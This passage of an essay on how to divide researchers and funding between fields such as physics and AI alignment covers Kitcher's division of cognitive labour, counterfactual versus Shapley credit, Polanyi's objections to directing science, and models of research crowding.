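Kitcher's chemists share one goal, so those using the method less likely to work are insurance in case the other fails. Physics and alignment have different goals, so a theory of gravity would not make up for a failure to control AI, and if both fields succeed, both successes count. The reason to divide people between them is therefore diminishing returns. The insurance argument applies within each field, for example between two approaches to supervising the same AI systems. The same stopping rule applies across fields if the analyst multiplies each field's extra progress by its value.

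Even within a field, few research programmes end with one decisive answer. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) describe how one group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, another built them into a strand and a third studied the strand's electronic properties. Each result gave the next group something to work on. In their simulation of such research, "mavericks" who avoided approaches that others had tried did far better than "followers", and adding a few mavericks also made the followers more productive. The simulated landscape of approaches was very simple, but the result supports trying a new approach when joining a crowded field.

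*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) also criticises Kitcher and Strevens for taking the rival theories as given. Somebody has to invent new theories, and that takes labour away from developing the old ones. A perfect division of people among today's approaches to alignment would be a mistake if all of those approaches are wrong. Kitcher expected the difficulty of retraining to hinder people from moving between fields, and the pivot penalty suggests he was right.

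### Credit when contributions depend on each other

The counterfactual value of a person's work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. The philosopher William MacAskill defends this measure in a passage quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". The measure causes problems when people add up the value they each claim.

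Suppose that a theorist working alone would produce 4 units of good and an experimenter 2, but together they produce 12. Without the theorist, 10 of the 12 units would be lost, and without the experimenter, 8 would be. Their counterfactual values add up to 18, half as much again as they produced. Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoid this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined:

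| Order | Theorist adds | Experimenter adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist first | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Experimenter first | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Counterfactual values can also add up to less than the total value. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that Leibniz and Newton would each have invented calculus without the other, so neither made a counterfactual difference. Each has a Shapley value of half the total. The same split solves Häggström's puzzle about two teams that proved the same conjecture on the same day, if the aim is to share the credit.

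Sempere goes further and recommends Shapley values as a guide to action. In one example, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or fund separate projects worth 10 units each. If both use counterfactual value, each counts all 15 units of the joint project and prefers it, although the separate projects would yield 20 in total. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who use Shapley values choose the separate projects. If twenty people who use counterfactual value are all indispensable to a project worth 100 units, each counts all 100 and turns down a solo project worth 10, so together they produce 100 units instead of 200.

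But a donor who can't change the other donor's mind really does add 15 units by completing the joint project, and only 10 by going elsewhere. The mistake is to treat the other donor's choice as fixed when the two could agree on a plan. Shapley values can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a colleague is certain to produce a result worth 3 units. Someone who duplicates it adds nothing but gets a Shapley value of 1.5. A different project worth 1 unit, which nobody else would do, has a Shapley value of 1, so choosing by Shapley value would waste the person's work. This is also a counterexample to Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value maximise the total.

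Someone deciding alone should use counterfactual value, based on a realistic forecast of what others will do. People who can make an agreement should compare the total value of each possible plan. Shapley values are best for dividing credit or prize money afterwards, and for helping a funder judge the records of groups that all claim the same success.

Shapley values can also show where the value of a job comes from. If seven equally good people apply for a post worth 100 units, no single applicant is needed, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. The Shapley value is 1.8 for each applicant and 87.5 for the organisation. (Sempere's figures of 2.4 and 85.7 are for six applicants.) When a field has many good candidates, most of the credit belongs to whoever creates the posts.

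Shapley values depend on how the analyst groups people. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The calculation also becomes impractical with many participants, because each additional participant doubles the number of possible groups.

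### The case against directing science

All these calculations assume that somebody can judge fields from outside. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought this impossible. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes some of the pieces away to work alone, hardly any will fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for the next step that someone else's piece has made possible. If one person directs them all, the group can do no better than that person's judgement. He argued that no scientist understands more than a small part of science, so a central planner would discard most of what the community knows.

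Polanyi also thought that nobody could foresee the benefits. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one, although the theory was forty years old. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Einstein could not have known of this use when he began, because it depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that other scientists had yet to make. Polanyi wrote that people can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

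Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made a similar case in his 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He gave much of the credit for radio to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who studied electromagnetic waves with no practical aim. On this view, if researchers had always gone where the foreseeable value was highest, they would have missed some of the most useful research ever done.

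Polanyi had also seen an official search for neglected fields fail. In 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list subjects that deserved more attention. He helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new research schools, with almost no effect. One was to be in analytical chemistry, but nobody told Polanyi, a professor of physical chemistry. He preferred to let universities hire the most distinguished candidates whatever their subject. Manchester's chair of physics had passed through four specialities in thirty years in this way, including radioactivity under Ernest Rutherford.

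This is a serious objection to the estimates of *V* for physics and alignment, which vary by a factor of hundreds depending on the forecaster. It is a weaker objection to comparing fields at all. Polanyi wanted grants to move from exhausted fields to growing ones, and believed that scientists' overlapping knowledge let them compare discoveries as different as those of astronomy and medicine. He objected to ranking fields by public benefit. But scientists can't tell from a result's scientific merit whether it will arrive before a deadline, and Polanyi accepted that they might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. The forecasters disagree about whether AI is such an emergency. The argument from unforeseen uses, like the earlier one about Newton and Darwin, is mainly an argument against moving everyone out of a field.

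### Why researchers crowd into the same fields

Polanyi compared free science to a market. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that a market in research sends too many people to "hot" areas, where the expected return per researcher is high. In the paper's model, this happens even if innovators receive the full social value of their discoveries.

Suppose two researchers can each work on one of two problems, one worth 3 units and the other 1.5. One person working on a problem has a 3-in-8 chance of solving it, and two together have a 1-in-2 chance. If both work on the better problem, they produce an expected 1.5 units, and if they split up they produce 1.69. But each expects 0.75 units from sharing the better problem and only 0.56 from working alone on the other, so both choose the better one, even though part of what the second researcher expects to gain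 is value the first would have expected to get alone.

When many researchers compete, they spread out until the average value per researcher is equal across areas, whereas the best allocation equalises the marginal value. Kitcher's prize-seekers misallocate themselves for the same reason. The two allocations match only for some returns curves, such as the square-root curve, where the marginal value is always half the average. In a standard model of patent races, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best allocation would produce up to about 20 per cent more value than competition does.

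Competition also affects timing, which makes the problem worse. A valuable question that nobody answers this year is still there next year, so society loses little by leaving some good questions for later. But a rival may answer them first, so competing researchers use up the best questions too soon and spend more resources switching to new ones. By Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculations, such losses could be far larger than 20 per cent. They attribute the whole problem to nobody owning unsolved questions, and suggest subsidies for less profitable lines of research.

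The model describes competition for rewards such as patents, and it doesn't show that theoretical physics is one of the overcrowded areas. Academics also choose problems out of curiosity, which may spread them more widely. The ideal planner in the model knows what every problem is worth, and Polanyi could accept the model's equations and still reply that no real ministry has that knowledge. The model does refute the idea that researchers' free choices are automatically the best. A funder can act on this without planning all of science, by paying a little more for good work in areas that researchers avoid.

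### A student, a funder and a government

A student should still use a marginal estimate, but for the field as it will be when they arrive. Someone who expects 1,000 others to make the same move should use the 33 in the table above instead of 100. MATS has 18 applicants for every offer, which suggests that many people have already heard the same advice. The more people have heard it, the more the choice should depend on personal fit, because the field will get its typical researchers anyway. A single student can hardly spread a career over several fields, since each change would bring a new pivot penalty, but a group of students can compare notes and divide themselves among fields according to what each does best.

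A small funder should usually concentrate on one field too. Suppose that alignment has 5,000 research-years behind it, another field has 20,000, and doubling the research-years in either field would be equally valuable. A funder who can pay for 1,000 research-years should put all of them into alignment, where even the last one does 3.3 times as much good as it would in the other field. It would make sense to support both only after alignment had gained 15,000 research-years. If a research-year does 10 units of good in one field and 1 in another, splitting the money evenly for its own sake gives up 45 per cent of the possible benefit.

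Uncertainty alone does not justify spreading funding across fields. Someone who wants to do the most expected good should prefer a 50% chance of 20 units of good to a certain 5. But besides diminishing returns, there are other good reasons to spread funding. A small grant in an unfamiliar field can show whether a larger one would be worthwhile. A funder who is unsure how much future people or pure knowledge should count may also refuse to base all their funding on one answer.

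For a government, the stopping rule applies to the whole research budget. Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, calls dividing a budget between fields the thorniest question in research funding. The US National Science Foundation fixes each field's budget in advance, while the European Research Council allocates money in proportion to applications. Under the European system, advice that persuades thousands of people to apply in one field also moves money there, whether or not their ideas are good. Fixed budgets prevent this, but they can keep money in a field after its best people have left.

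A government also has to consider how hard its decisions are to reverse. Polanyi argued that scientists can't write down all of their methods and have to pass some on from master to apprentice. If a country closed all its string theory groups, money alone could not restore them a generation later, because nobody would be left to train the students. That justifies keeping a small group in each promising field even when its marginal value looks low. The government can still give most new posts to the field with the highest marginal value, adding a few hundred at a time and recounting the researchers before each round.
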